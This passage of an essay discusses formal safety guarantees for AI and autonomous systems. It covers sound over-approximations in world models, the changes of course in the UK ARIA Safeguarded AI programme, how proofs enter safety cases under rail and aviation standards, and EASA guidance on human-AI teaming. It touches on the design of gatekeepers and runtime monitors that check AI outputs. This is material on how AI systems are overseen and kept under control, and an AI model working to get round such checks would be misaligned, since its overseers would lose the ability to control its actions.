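The harder question is whether a world model can leave out most of the world. The vehicle model leaves out battery chemistry and simply allows the charge to fall by anything from 0 to 12 units, which covers every chemical process that stays within that limit. Modellers call this a sound *over-approximation* because the model permits everything that can really happen, and some things that can't. If this works, Dickson's complete rules are unnecessary. But a model can also permit too much. One that allowed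 the battery to lose 100 units at any moment would be sound in any weather, but the app would have to refuse every order, and the guarantee would be vacuous.

For a battery, 12 units are enough to be safe and few enough to be useful. Nobody has shown that a bound can be both safe and useful for, say, the effects of an AI system's advice on the people who follow it. The Paris metro has a sound over-approximation that isn't vacuous, so one commenter on Ammann's reply goes too far in calling it "risible" to claim that these can exist. For open surroundings, though, the burden of proof is on those who promise a guarantee.

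When a guarantee depends on a drain of at most 12 units, anyone relying on it has a reason to monitor the system while it runs and knows to measure the drain. The same commenter likes the idea of such monitoring but adds that it would be pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee, which would be right if the guarantee were unconditional. The objection does apply to advocates who advertise the conclusion and leave out the conditions.

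### What became of the British programme

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple set up the programme, and Ammann now directs it. According to Ammann, the original plan in early 2024 was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

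The programme has since changed course twice. Dalrymple first cancelled a competition for a team that would train specialised AI for the purpose. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explains that general models had improved so quickly that he expected them to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway, and that he thought it more likely than not that he would have chosen none of the applicants. The £18 million set aside for the competition went to open-source tools for modelling and proof. According to the programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, a planned second round of projects on physical systems will not go ahead, and eight cybersecurity projects are receiving £22 million instead.

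ARIA says it made the decision because AI progress has made cyberattacks more urgent and because international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Critics could instead take it as an admission that guarantees don't work outside computers. The decision fits both explanations, so it is weak evidence either way. The first round of projects on physical systems continues, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains whose team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry. Ammann still hopes to certify physical systems that consist of a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, the same design as the car that pulls over on the hard shoulder.

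The two sides have come close to agreeing, at least on cybersecurity. Software is the one part of the world for which people have complete or nearly complete rules. Ammann cites an earlier American programme in which verified components withstood prolonged attacks by expert testers, even aboard a helicopter, and Hatfield-Dodds supports such work. ARIA now invites further proposals for components with machine-checked proofs under stated threat models and assumptions, a more modest and more credible product than safe AI. ARIA's programme ends in 2027, so there are no results yet to judge it by.

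### How a proof enters a safety case

An assessor who has to approve the delivery vehicle won't settle this dispute, and doesn't need to. She will ask for a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular surroundings. A small one for the battery could look like this:

```
CLAIM  The vehicle does not run out of charge on the road.

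  1  In the model, it leaves only with enough charge.
        evidence: discharged obligations, review of the invariants
  2  The onboard program behaves like the model.
        evidence: translation record, tests on the actual processor
  3  The gauge is accurate to within one unit.
        evidence: calibration
  4  Trips and cold weather use no more than the stated charge.
        evidence: measurements, including winter
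  5  If 3 or 4 fails, the vehicle notices in time to stop safely.
        evidence: tests with deliberate faults
```

The refinement proof supports only line 1, but it makes the other lines much easier to write because lines 3 and 4 come straight from its hypotheses. It also reveals a gap in the argument. The proof uses whole units, so line 3 requires the modeller to subtract one more unit somewhere, and an assessor would want to see where.

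Rail assessors have decades of practice with such arguments. Under the European standard EN 50128, a developer may use formal methods to build and verify software. The assessor also wants evidence that the staff are competent, quality management works, verification was independent enough and the tools are suitable. A translator that generates code for the train needs stronger evidence than an editor, because its errors can end up in that code. The standard treats generic software separately from the data that adapt it to one line, and the vehicle model is divided the same way. Its proofs hold for any capacity and costs that satisfy the axioms, so somebody must check that each town's actual figures satisfy them.

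Assessors accept proofs that hold only under certain conditions. *Formal Methods in Safety Critical Railway Systems* describes a system that the French authorities approved. Its proved model guarantees correct behaviour "in absence of failure of its components", so evidence about component failures has to come from other parts of the safety case.

In civil aviation, the supplement DO-333 explains how formal methods can count towards software approval under the main standard, DO-178C. An applicant can replace some reviews and tests with proofs, but must show that the method is sound and justify every assumption it relies on. The applicant must still test the compiled program on the real hardware, and the 16 bugs illustrate why.

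Ammann points out that any assessor who didn't produce a proof needs good reason to believe that it concerns the system in front of her "and not some other system". For the vehicle, the company would have to record which versions of the model, translator, compiler and program belong together, and let the assessor rerun the proofs. If the company updates the program, line 2 of the safety case lapses until somebody renews it.

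The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published non-binding guidance on teams of people and machines in a 2024 concept paper on machine learning. EASA distinguishes AI that assists a person from *human-AI teaming*, which it divides into *cooperation* and *collaboration*. In cooperation, the machine carries out tasks to help achieve the person's goal. In collaboration, the two pursue a shared goal, need a shared understanding of the situation, and can redistribute the work as the situation changes. The delivery vehicle cooperates with its customer. A vehicle that discussed with its remote driver which of them should steer round a lorry would be closer to collaboration.

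EASA expects applicants to define the conditions under which the system may operate and to monitor whether it stays within them, which is close to monitoring each assumption. It also expects explanations that users can understand and receive in time to act, and an evaluation of how people work with the system. The invariant that the app never overstates the charge would be good evidence that an explanation is accurate. To find out whether dispatchers understand the explanation in time and act on it, the company would have to test them with the display on a simulated cold night and see whether they keep the vehicle at the depot.
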